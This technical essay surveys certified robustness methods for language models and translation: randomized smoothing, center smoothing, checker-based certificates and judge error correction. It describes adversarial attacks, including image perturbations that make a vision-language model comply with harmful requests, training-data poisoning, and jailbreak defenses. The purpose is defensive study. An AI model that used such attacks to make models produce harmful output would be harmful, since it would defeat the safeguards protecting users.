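Δ = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · qᵣ,

where qᵢ is the smallest overlap between the set of the i-th changed word and the set of any of its permitted synonyms. With overlaps of 0.9, six replacements leave 53% of the copies identical and seven leave 48%. Seven are therefore too many to certify, even if every noisy copy of the original gets the same label.

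Film reviews contain far more than seven replaceable words, and Ye and colleagues allow the attacker to change all of them. Their method can still succeed because of how it builds the sets. It links words through chains of synonyms, and if a linked group has fewer than 100 members, every word in it gets the whole group as its set. The overlap is then exactly 1, so swapping words within the group does not weaken the guarantee. For these words, the method works much like merging synonyms before the text reaches the model, except that the model receives a random member of the group instead of a fixed one.

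The size of the sets matters a great deal. These results are for a convolutional network on film reviews:

| Largest set size | Accuracy on clean text | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

The method needs only the model's outputs, so Ye and colleagues could also apply it to BERT, for which interval bounds had given no usable guarantees. BERT reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% with this method, compared with 79.74% for a small network with Jia and colleagues' interval method. Without protection, BERT classified 91% of clean reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under attack.

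Synonym noise is fairly mild, since replacing words with random synonyms often preserves a sentence's topic and most of its grammar. But the certificate covers only the listed synonyms, so it doesn't protect against typos. This noise would also harm translation more than sentiment classification, because a translation has to preserve the difference between near-synonyms such as "best" and "better".

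### The noise has to hide most of the sentence

Noise that hides words instead of exchanging them can cover arbitrary replacements. RanMASK, by Zeng and colleagues, replaces a random share of the words with a mask symbol. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes random elements of the sequence and closes the gaps.

Let h be the probability that the noise hides any given word, and suppose an attacker replaces r words. Hide the same positions in both sentences. If these include all r changed positions, the two copies are identical, and when the noise treats each word independently this happens with probability hʳ. So Δ is 1 − hʳ, and the winner keeps its majority if

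hʳ > 1.5 − p.

RanMASK hides a fixed number of words, so its exact formula differs slightly from this one, but the two are close for long texts. For a single replaced word, h must be greater than 1.5 − p. Since p cannot exceed 1, the noise must hide more than half of the words. If p is 0.9, it must hide more than 60%. For three replaced words, if p is 0.95, it must hide about 82%.

Some methods subtract less than the full Δ. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023), for example, multiplies Δ by a factor β. Only votes from copies that show a changed word can be lost, and some of those were not voting for the winner anyway. Subtracting less helps when p is low but does not remove the limit, because only a share hʳ of the copies is certain to stay the same. If that share is below one half, the proof has to assume the attacker can turn all the other copies against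 the winner.

Unlike masking, deletion also covers edits that change the length of the text. If the attacker inserts a word, the noise deletes it with probability h and leaves no gap. If the attacker deletes a word, the noise deletes the same word from the original's copy with probability h. Any r insertions, deletions and replacements (a Levenshtein distance of r) therefore leave at least hʳ of the copies identical. A typo that splits one token into three counts as one replacement and two insertions, so certifying it requires a deletion rate of at least 79%. If the noise deletes whole words, the same typo counts as one edit.

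Milder noise made of random typos can't certify a translation against typos, because the noisy copies of the original and attacked words overlap too little. Suppose the noise replaces each word with a random string within one edit of it, and the attacker changes "nine" to "nixe". With 26 letters, each word has 231 such strings, counting the word itself, and the two words share only 29. Their noisy copies would agree about 13% of the time, but a majority vote needs more than 50%.

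Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested deletion on malware detection, in which a classifier reads the bytes of a program file and decides whether the program is malicious. On one of their two collections of files, the results were:

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
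| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, the method correctly classified 91% of the test files and certified each of those against 128 edits. This took about a thousand runs per file, whereas checking every edited version would have taken more than 10³⁰⁸. The median radius of 137 is one below the maximum the formula allows at this deletion rate, so almost all the runs on the typical file must have agreed. Results were weaker on the other collection, where accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% when the noise deleted 99% of the bytes.

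A malware detector can tolerate this because it only has to give one yes-or-no answer about a very long file. The reported radii suggest that a typical file had around 250,000 bytes, so more than a thousand remained even after the noise deleted 99.5% of them. News topics are nearly as easy to recognise from fragments. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that on a collection of news articles RanMASK was right 91.1% of the time with 90% of the words masked, and certified a median of five changed words. The same table lists one certified word for RanMASK at a masking rate of 40%, which the bound above rules out, so its figures for lower rates need caution. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reduced the masking rate from 90% to 30% to preserve more accuracy, but at 30% the bound cannot certify even one word.

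A translation has to convey nearly every word of its source. At a deletion rate of 60%, a 20-word sentence keeps about eight words, and each word is missing from most of the copies. If the sentence contains "not", the vote will keep the negation only if the model can infer it from the remaining words. Deleting characters is no better, since "The meeting begins at nine" might become "hmtg gstne".

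Better models cannot fully solve this, because the certificate also covers word changes that alter the meaning. Huang, Marchant and colleagues note that "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are both one word away from "He likes cat", so a model certified against any one-word change to that sentence must get at least one of them wrong. A translation system with this certificate would have to ignore the verb. The noise should hide only differences that shouldn't affect the translation. Synonym sampling comes closer to this than deletion does, as would a spelling corrector that maps typos to the intended word.

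Later work has refined these methods, but still only for classification and ranking. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies deletion to the tokens of ordinary text and to tasks with more than two labels, and *AdaptDel* (2025) makes the deletion rate adaptable. *RobustMask* (2025) uses masking to protect models that rank documents.

### Smoothing a large language model

*CluCERT* applies smoothing to large language models and tries to avoid the damage done by masks. It has four steps:

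1. A language model ranks the input's words by importance, and the method keeps only a fixed number of the most important ones.
2. The method picks random positions and fills them with synonyms, chosen from a dictionary and by the similarity of their vectors.
3. It groups the resulting copies by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
4. The language model labels the remaining copies, and the most common label wins.

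The method certifies the winner if its probability exceeds that of every rival by more than 2γΔ, where Δ comes from the masking argument and γ, a number between 0 and 1, represents how stable the filled-in meaning is. When the filter in the third step removes copies whose meaning has drifted, the vote becomes more lopsided and the radius grows.

Each of the first three steps makes the guarantee harder to interpret. The radius counts changes to the shortened text, but an edit to the full sentence may also alter which words the first step keeps. The masking argument assumes that a hidden word has no effect on the masked text, but a synonym depends on the word it replaced. If the attacker changes "thoughtful" to something unrelated, the synonyms change too, and setting γ below 1 only reduces the assumed loss. The attacker's edit may also change which group is the largest, so a proof has to bound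 the filter's behaviour on both the original and the altered sentence.

The language model in this method still works as a classifier, because the vote is over a set of labels. *CluCERT* also includes arithmetic word problems, where different copies can yield the same number, but a full translation has no such short answer to vote on.

### Whole sentences do not win votes

If each of 20 words in a translation has a 95% chance of coming out the same on a noisy copy, and the words vary independently, the full sentence repeats only 36% of the time. Each word would need a chance of about 97% for the sentence to win a majority. The general form of Cohen and colleagues' certificate compares the winner with the runner-up instead of with one half. Under Gaussian noise, a sentence with 36% of the votes could therefore still have a certified radius of 0.64σ if no rival had more than 5%. Hiding words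 does not allow this, because at least half of the copies must stay identical however many rivals there are.

In practice the votes scatter much more widely. Speech recognition is a useful test case because the output is a sentence and one can add Gaussian noise directly to the input audio. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, even with their most stable models. Finding the most likely transcript would take thousands of runs. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of word edits between the transcript and the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text. With 100 copies, voting on whole sentences gave an error rate of 27% at their lower noise level, the same as a single noisy copy. At the higher level, voting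 gave 69%, against 63% for a single copy.

Voting word by word works much better. Olivier and Raj used ROVER, an older program that aligns several transcripts and picks the most common word at each position. They also trained the recogniser on noisy audio. With 16 copies at the higher noise level, the error rate was 12%, compared with 16% for a single copy. The undefended recogniser had an error rate of 9.7% on clean audio.

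This defence also helped against attacks. When an attacker tried to ruin the transcript with noise 25 decibels quieter than the speech, the error rate was 100% without the defence and 60% with it. To force a chosen sentence on the defended recogniser, the attacker had to raise the noise from 27 decibels below the speech to 8 below, which is clearly audible. The attacks took the defence's random noise into account, so the defence did not work only by confusing the attacker's gradients. These results are still empirical, and Olivier and Raj do not certify the output of the word vote.

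Random noise and voting can give a weaker guarantee. For a fixed transcript s and allowed error rate k, if a noisy copy's transcript is within k of s with probability p, then after any change to the audio smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), more than half of the noisy transcripts are still within k of s. The proof treats whether a transcript is within k of s as a yes-or-no label and applies the classifier result. The guarantee limits how the noisy transcripts spread, but does not directly limit the one transcript that the system returns. Olivier and Raj never computed such a certificate, because each would have taken tens of thousands of runs of a large recogniser.

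### Certifying many words together

A translation system could vote on one token at a time. Given the tokens chosen so far, it would run the model on many noisy copies of the source and append the most popular next token. Each step is then an ordinary classification, and if every token has a certificate, no perturbation covered by all the certificates can change the translation. No experiment described here does this, and it would have the same problems as certifying greedy decoding. Good alternatives such as "begins" and "starts" would split the vote, and one uncertified token would leave the full translation without a guarantee. With 100,000 runs per token, a 20-token translation would take two million runs.

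The chances of statistical error add up as well. If each of 20 certificates has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 2%. Kumar and Goldstein describe the same problem in image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. For large images, methods that certify each pixel separately often have to leave some pixels undecided.

A *collective certificate* proves that at least a certain number of outputs will stay unchanged under any allowed edit to the input. It is less pessimistic than separate certificates because it takes into account that one altered input must cause all the changes. Suppose a model has 20 outputs, and any single edit can affect at most three of them. If every output has some edit that can change it, none can be certified separately, but any one edit still leaves at least 17 outputs unchanged.

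This works best when each output depends on a small part of the input, as in labelling pixels or tagging the words of a sentence. In a translation model, any source token can influence the whole output. One extra word at the start of the translation also shifts every later word, which makes it hard to count how many words are unchanged by comparing positions. A distance that allows for insertions avoids this problem, but the certificate then has to cover the translation as a whole.

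### The translation in the middle

*Center smoothing*, Kumar and Goldstein's method, looks for an output that is close to the majority of outputs, rather than one that wins a majority vote. Using a distance d between outputs, it finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs on noisy copies of the input, and returns the ball's centre, f̄(x). A few wild outputs have little effect, since they can fall outside the ball.

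The proof rests on the fact that two majorities must overlap. Suppose that a ball of radius R around f̄(x) contains more than half of the noisy outputs for x, and still does for every altered input x′ in the perturbation set. The smallest ball for x′ also contains at least half of the outputs for x′. Together the two balls hold more than 100% of them, so at least one output y lies in both. The radius of the ball for x′ is at most R, because the ball around f̄(x) already holds more than half of the outputs for x′ and the method picks the smallest ball. By the triangle inequality,

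d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ d(f̄(x), y) + d(y, f̄(x′)) ≤ 2R.

Finding the exact centre can be too hard, so the method returns the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This suits translation because the result is always a sentence the model produced. But the ball around that output may have up to twice the smallest possible radius, so the limit on the change rises from 2R to 3R.

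To find R from noisy copies of x alone, one needs a ball that is full enough to keep its majority after any permitted shift. For Gaussian noise and shifts of length up to ε, it must contain a share

p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/2 + τ) + ε/σ)

of the outputs, where τ is a safety margin for sampling error. Kumar and Goldstein usually set τ to 0.05. If ε equals σ, then p is about 87%, and if ε is twice σ, p is 98%.

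This condition is demanding for translations. If distance runs from 0 to 1, a limit of 3R guarantees nothing once R reaches one third. Guaranteeing that the output changes by at most 0.3 requires about 87% of the noisy translations to be within 0.1 of the central one. In Fadaee and Monz's experiment, a single small edit caused a major change in 13% of a Transformer's translations, which would account for all the outputs allowed to fall outside that distance. Smoothing noise usually changes more than one word, though current models are probably more stable.

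Kumar and Goldstein list language as an intended application, but their experiments were on images. In one, a face detector drew a box around a face, and they measured the distance between two boxes as one minus the ratio of their shared area to the total area they cover. With ε set to twice σ, the certified distance was consistently below 0.2, so no permitted perturbation could reduce the overlap below 80%. Translations of one sentence have much more room to differ than the noisy boxes, which presumably lay very close together because a photograph with one face has one right place for the box.

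They also write that the method does not depend critically on Gaussian noise, though they tested no other kind. Applying it to edited text is therefore an inference, but the overlap proof still holds, and only the formula for p changes. If an edit can change the share of outputs in any ball by at most Δ, the ball must contain at least 1/2 + τ + Δ of the outputs. When the noise hides 90% of the words, this minimum is 65% if the attacker may change one word and 82% if the attacker may change three.

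But hiding words has the same limit as before. With τ at 0.05, the noise must hide at least 55% of the words to certify one change. The outputs may then cluster well enough, but around a translation of fragments. A model that writes the same vague sentence whenever it sees too little text would get a strong certificate. Synonym noise is the more plausible choice because it leaves more of the meaning intact, but its guarantee covers only the synonyms on the list.

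### Which distances between translations qualify?

Levenshtein distance, counted in tokens, is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, as the overlap proof requires. Dividing it by the length of the longer sentence would make long and short sentences comparable, but it breaks the triangle inequality. For example, "yes no" and "no yes" are two edits apart, so dividing by two gives a distance of 1. Each is one edit from "yes no yes", so dividing by three gives a distance of one third. These two distances add up to two thirds, which is less than the direct distance of 1.

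The Jaccard distance, which Kumar and Goldstein used for boxes, also works for sets of words. It is one minus the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sentences. It runs from 0 to 1 and satisfies the triangle inequality, but it ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are at distance zero. Using pairs of neighbouring words instead raises the distance to 0.4.

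BLEU does not qualify, because one minus BLEU, used as a distance, can violate the triangle inequality. In its basic form, BLEU is zero when no four-word sequence matches. In a sentence of nine different words, replacing either the fourth or the sixth word gives a distance of about 0.40. Replacing both leaves no four-word sequence intact and gives a distance of 1, which is more than the two separate distances combined (about 0.8).

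Scores like chrF, which combine precision with recall, fail in a similar way even if both count equally. Two sentences that share nothing are at distance 1, but a third sentence that contains both can be one third away from each, which violates the triangle inequality. For sets of words, this kind of distance satisfies the inequality up to a factor of two. Center smoothing allows such a factor, but the guarantee is weaker. With a factor of two, the practical limit rises from 3R to 10R, so a distance between 0 and 1 would need R below 0.1 to prove anything.

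A learned distance will always satisfy the triangle inequality if a fixed network converts each translation into a vector and the distance is the ordinary one between vectors. Kumar and Goldstein did something similar for images, but they used squared differences, which introduced the factor of two. Whether such a distance is useful for translation depends on the network. If removing "not" barely changes the vector, the certificate will not rule out that change.

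### The number of translations needed

By default, Kumar and Goldstein use 10,000 noisy copies to find the centre, another 10,000 to check it, and a million to compute the certificate. At 100 translations per second, that would take almost three hours per sentence.

Their formulas permit far smaller samples. With τ at 0.05 and an error probability of 0.5% for the centre, the minimum is about 1,200 copies for finding it and the same number for checking it. At that size the check would fail about half the time, so 4,000 for each is more realistic. The certificate stage uses a ball slightly larger than p requires, to allow for sampling error:

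q = p + √(ln(1/α) / 2m),

where m is the number of copies, α is the permitted error probability, and q is the share of sampled outputs that the ball must contain. With p at 87% and α at 0.5%, m must be at least 157 to keep q at or below 1. With 1,000 copies, q is 92%, which is not much stricter than the 87% that unlimited sampling would allow. The total is then about 9,000 translations, or 90 seconds at the same speed. In their own face-detection experiment, Kumar and Goldstein used 5,000 copies for the centre and 10,000 for the certificate.

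Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that smoothing can often work with a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual samples, but their analysis relies on sorting outputs into classes. Center smoothing also has to compare its outputs in pairs, and 4,000 translations make about eight million pairs. Comparing that many pairs is feasible with edit distance but takes a lot of compute with any score that runs a neural network on each pair.

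The system must repeat most of this computation for every request. The guarantee compares the smoothed translations of x and x′, so the system must smooth every translation, even when the user doesn't ask for a certificate. With the smaller samples, each sentence takes 8,000 decodings, and only the last 1,000 are optional.

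## Can a guarantee cover one property of the output instead of the whole text?

Requiring the output to stay identical forbids harmless changes of wording, while limiting the distance between sentences can allow a dangerous change, such as a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg. An alternative is to certify only the part of the output that matters. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) observes that robustness methods usually treat generated text as a whole, and examines which parts become unstable when the prompt changes.

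### Turning sentences into classes

This approach needs a checker, a program that assigns each output to one of a few classes, such as "gives the dose as 5 mg" and "does not". If f is the model and h is the checker, h(f(x)) maps an input to a class, so the pair is a classifier however many different sentences f can produce. Randomized smoothing makes no assumptions about how a classifier works inside, so its certificate applies to the pair. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states more generally that smoothing certifies the average of any bounded function, which includes a yes-or-no verdict counted as 1 or 0.

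Seferis and colleagues use this reduction to certify vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and write a reply. They add Gaussian noise to the image and leave the prompt alone. They propose three kinds of checker:

- A language model labels each reply as harmful or harmless.
- For a robot with a fixed list of commands, such as "gripper-open", the commands are the classes, and the checker only has to correct typos in them.
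- A language model groups replies that mean the same. It compares each new reply with the stored ones, then either adds a vote to the one that matches or stores the reply as a new answer. The system returns the stored answer with the most votes.

With the harm checker, the smoothed system returns a label instead of a reply. The certificate guarantees that for any image within the radius, most noisy copies would lead to harmless replies. Almost half of the replies could still be harmful, so the certificate does not guarantee that a single reply drawn at random is harmless.

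Grouping replies by meaning is closest to what translation needs, but it fits the proof less well because the classifier theorem assumes fixed classes, and these groups can depend on the order in which the replies arrive. Suppose the checker treats "around nine" as equivalent to both "at nine" and "between eight and ten", but doesn't treat those two as equivalent to each other. All three form one group if "around nine" comes first, but "between eight and ten" starts its own group if "at nine" comes first.

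### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose that a share p of the replies to noisy copies are truly harmless, and that the checker gives the wrong label with probability e, whichever label is right. It then labels as harmless the harmless replies it gets right and the harmful ones it gets wrong:

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

Solving for p gives Seferis and colleagues' correction,

p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

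If the checker labels 90% of replies harmless (q = 0.90) and errs 5% of the time (e = 0.05), p is 0.85/0.90, or about 94%. The correction raises the estimate because random errors make any majority look smaller. Seferis and colleagues also prove that q is a lower limit on p when q is above one half and e is unknown but below one half.

The correction is safe only if e is not overestimated. If someone assumes an error rate of 10% for a checker that makes no errors, a q of 90% becomes a p of 100%, and the certified radius has no limit. Using the uncorrected q avoids this.

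The theorem also assumes that there are only two types of answer and that both types of error are equally common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. If 45% of the answers are good, this judge accepts 0.9 × 45% + 0.3 × 55% = 57% of them. It accepts most of the answers although most are bad, so q is no longer a safe limit, even with both error rates well below one half.

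*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the general correction. If the checker accepts a share a of good outputs and a share b of bad ones,

p = (q − b)/(a − b),

which gives the right answer here: (0.57 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.45. People have to label a sample of outputs to estimate a and b, and the estimates add their own uncertainty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying this correction indiscriminately, because its variance grows rapidly as the judge gets worse. The paper also distinguishes between calibrating a judge once for several models and calibrating it for each model separately.

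Even calibrating separately for each model may not be enough, because a certificate applies to a single input. Suppose a checker misses one euphemism for a weapon, and the model uses it in nine out of ten replies to a particular prompt. The checker's error rate on that prompt is then about 90%, however well it does on a benchmark, and the certificate would prove that the system keeps labelling those replies harmless.

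An attacker might also look for a perturbation that misleads both the model and the checker. The proof still holds if the checker reads only the output, because the certificate on q covers every output the altered input could produce, including those the checker misjudges, so the majority verdict stays the same. The limit on truly harmful replies also holds. Whether a reply is truly harmful is a fixed yes-or-no property of the output, so once p is known for the original input, smoothing limits how far any permitted change can lower it. The checker's error rate therefore matters only for outputs from noisy copies of the original input.

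The smoothing proof does not cover the checker's verdict if the checker also takes the altered source directly as input, as a quality-estimation model or a language-model judge does. The attacker's text then reaches the checker without noise. Giving the checker the same noisy copy as the model restores the proof, but the checker then tests whether the output fits the noisy copy rather than what the writer wrote.

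### Fewer samples, but only for images

Seferis and colleagues also worked out how much of the radius a smaller sample preserves. If the winning class nearly always has at least 70% of the votes, n noisy copies give on average about

1 − 1.64 · z/√n

of the radius that unlimited sampling would give, where z is about 3.29 for their error probability of 0.1%. This comes to 46% for 100 copies and 95% for 10,000, so using a hundredth of the copies should preserve about half the radius.

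They tested this on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with Gemma 2 as the harm checker. The prompts made harmful requests, such as asking for instructions for robbing a bank, and the attack they wanted to rule out alters the accompanying image so that the model complies. With 100 noisy copies of the image, the average radius was about half of that with 10,000, as predicted, and the share of prompts certified at a given radius fell by about 15%. On four GPUs, a certificate took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000, compared with 1.6 seconds for an ordinary reply. At least one prompt could not be certified with any number of copies, because the model mostly gave harmful replies to the noisy images.

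None of this covers changes to the text, which Seferis and colleagues leave to future work. The reduction solves the problem of too many possible outputs, but the noise must still suit the input.

Some work on text certifies only a verdict on the prompt, not the model's reply. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) erases parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If an attacker adds a limited number of tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the original, so the filter catches the attack at least as often as it catches unaltered harmful prompts. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead votes over random subsets of the prompt's meaningful tokens and returns "safe", "harmful" or no verdict. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) calls it an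 "ad hoc workaround" to certify detectors instead of full generation models.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to attackers who change text and image together. The paper proves that separate certificates for text and image cannot simply be combined, because an attacker can stay within both limits and still change the classifier's verdict on the pair. Its system therefore adds noise to both at once. It certifies a safety classifier on text-image pairs that are unsafe only in combination.

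If the attacker could only add tokens at the end, the system certified robustness to about three added tokens on average. If the attacker could change any tokens, the average was 0.33, so at least two thirds of the examples had no certificate for even one change. These averages cover only the 100 of 400 examples for which at least one of the compared methods certified something.

The system also reports "unsafe" whenever the estimated unsafe share of noisy copies exceeds 0.0046%, or about one in 22,000, instead of taking a majority vote. This makes an "unsafe" result much easier to certify, but it proves only that an unsafe input stays flagged. A translation system usually needs the opposite guarantee, that a correct dose stays correct.

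Some guarantees also depend on assumptions about the attacker. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) examines SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the replies. SmoothLLM's original proof assumes that an attack always fails once enough characters change. The paper assumes only that the attack fails with high probability, and estimates that probability from two known kinds of attack. The guarantee would not cover a new attack that tolerates more changes.

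### Ruling out a harmful output

Ghitu and Wicker study an attacker who corrupts the training data but not the input. They distinguish two guarantees that are also useful for translation. One is stability, in the exact sense used so far. The other is validity, which means the attacker cannot make the model produce an output from a specified harmful set.

They illustrate the difference with cleaning advice. A safe answer begins with "You" and recommends bleach and water, while a dangerous one begins with "To" and recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. Under stability, changing "You" to "To" counts as a failure, even though that change alone is harmless. Validity rules out only the dangerous mixture. In a laboratory instruction, by contrast, changing 2.3 g to 2.2 g may matter, so stability is the better requirement.

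As with greedy decoding, a certificate for "2.3g" alone would not be enough, because it holds only if the earlier words stay the same. Changing the first word from "Add" to "Pipette" can alter every later probability, even if the attack never targeted the figure.

The defence splits the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each. The models vote on each token, and the winning token is added to every model's prefix. Changing one training example affects only one shard, so it changes at most one vote. If the leading token is ahead by at least 2k + 1 votes, changing k examples cannot change the winner.

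For validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation counts how many votes an attacker would have to move to make a particular harmful token win. Suppose 20 models give eight votes to A, seven to B, three to C and two to the harmful token. Moving one vote from A to B changes the output, so A has no stability certificate. To make the harmful token win outright, the attacker must move five votes. Moving four could at best produce a tie, but moving three from A and two from B gives the harmful token seven votes and leaves A and B with five each.

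To certify a whole phrase, the method assumes at each position that the model has already written the harmful phrase up to that point, then takes the smallest number of changes found at any position. The result is cautious, because an attacker must force the right token at every position to produce the phrase. But the certificate covers only that exact sequence of tokens, so a different wording, such as "mix ammonia with bleach", would need its own.

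Ghitu and Wicker tested both guarantees on models trained to give helpful and harmless replies, with 20 shards. For Gemma2-2B, the average certified lengths in tokens were:

| Training examples changed | Output stays identical | Chosen harmful text ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.75 | 20.49 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 18.45 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 8.19 |

The columns are not strictly comparable because the sampling settings differed. A better voting rule raised the stability figures to between 0.78 and 8.31, still well below the validity figures.

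A larger experiment used 500 small models, each trained to choose software tools on 100 of 50,000 examples. In the median test case, an attacker had to corrupt at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to force a different valid tool call. Running all 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per reply, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

This protection does not cover altered inputs. The proof works because one corrupted training example reaches only one model, whereas a typo in a source sentence reaches all 500 and might change every vote.

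### Limits that hold for every input

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, drop the perturbation set altogether. They limit the probability of an unwanted output for every possible input, however an attacker writes it. Their method uses a second, much smaller model, the guide, which they train only on text from the permitted subject. The main model proposes an output y of N tokens with probability L(y | x). The guide, which never sees the input x, gives y the probability G(y). The system accepts y only if

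L(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · G(y),

where k sets how strict the test is, and otherwise tries again, up to T times. In any one try, the probability of proposing and accepting y is either zero or at most 2ᵏᴺ · G(y). Over T tries, it is at most

T · 2ᵏᴺ · G(y),

which does not depend on x.

For example, if k is 3, the main model may give each token, on average, up to eight times the guide's probability. If the guide averages 0.1 per token on a 20-token medical sentence, the limit for one try is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If it averages 0.01 on a 20-token sentence about tax fraud, the limit is 0.08²⁰, or about 10⁻²².

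Emde and colleagues applied this to a medical question-answering model that scored 73.4% on a standard test. The score fell to 66.7% when they limited the probability of each unwanted answer in a sample to 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% when they limited it to 10⁻¹⁰. The limit applies to each answer separately, so if there are a million unwanted answers, each with a probability of up to 10⁻⁵, the model could still be certain to give one of them.

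A service that translates only medical leaflets could use such a limit to avoid producing a bomb threat like the one Google's system once generated from near-gibberish, but the limit would not ensure accurate translations. The guide doesn't take the source text as input, and Emde and colleagues note that it may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. It would probably assign similar probabilities to "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg".

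*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) certifies bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a single prompt will pass a check, taking into account every reply the model might give. The program builds a tree of possible outputs, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and a checker labels each finished output. If the outputs found so far that pass have a total probability of 70% and those that fail have 5%, the true pass rate must lie between 70% and 95%. Further search narrows the range. Unlike a smoothing certificate, these bounds involve no sampling error, but they still describe only the checker's verdicts.

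The method doesn't cover altered prompts, but one could run it on each of them if there are few enough. Wadhwa and colleagues processed 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, about five seconds each, with outputs of at most 32 tokens. At that rate, all 5,327 one-edit versions of a 100-character sentence would take about seven and a half hours. Many results might be inconclusive, though, since the average range for one model's toxicity test was still 68% to 91%.

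### An illustration: certifying a dose

In this hypothetical example, a system translates "Take 5 mg daily with a large glass of water before your evening meal" into German. An attacker may replace any of four words with a listed synonym, such as "big" for "large". Numbers, units and "daily" have no listed substitutes.

The checker finds every dose in the translation and returns "5 mg" if that is the only dose, and "other" if not. It must read each number in full, because a search for the characters "5 mg" would also accept "15 mg" and the German "0,5 mg".

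The system makes 1,000 noisy copies of the sentence, replacing each of the four words with a random member of its synonym set, and translates them all. Suppose the checker returns "5 mg" for 980 of the translations. The true share across all possible noisy copies is then at least 96%, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. If each word's set shares at least 90% of its members with the set of any permitted substitute, the noisy copies of the original and altered sentences can be paired so that at least 0.9⁴, or 66%, are identical. The attacker can therefore lower the share by at most 34 percentage points, to 62%, and "5 mg" remains the majority answer. With five replaceable words the lower bound would be 55%, but with six it would be 49%, and the certificate would fail.

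The vote selects only a dose, and the patient needs a full sentence, so the system returns one of the sampled translations that contain the winning dose. The certificate guarantees that for every permitted combination of synonyms, the returned translation almost certainly gives 5 mg and no other dose. The words around the figure can vary, so good alternatives such as "begins" and "starts" no longer split the vote.

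The guarantee would still hold if the German translation had "hourly" instead of "daily", or contained an instruction not to take the medicine. It would also hold if the right figure appeared next to the wrong name in a leaflet about two drugs. The certificate doesn't cover typos, synonyms missing from the lists, or inserted instructions either.

For this property, a plain filter gives a stronger guarantee than the smoothing certificate and needs less computation, because it uses only one translation. The source also states the dose, so a system can compare the two figures and refuse to answer if they differ. It will then never return a dose that disagrees with the source, whatever the attacker does to the other words. However, an attacker who finds a synonym that makes the model get the dose wrong can block the translation altogether. The smoothing certificate also proves that the system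 will still answer.

The filter works because a simple rule can extract a dose from text in both languages. Checking whether a German sentence forbids what the English one forbids is harder, and a learned checker for negation would bring back the problem of errors concentrated on particular sentences.
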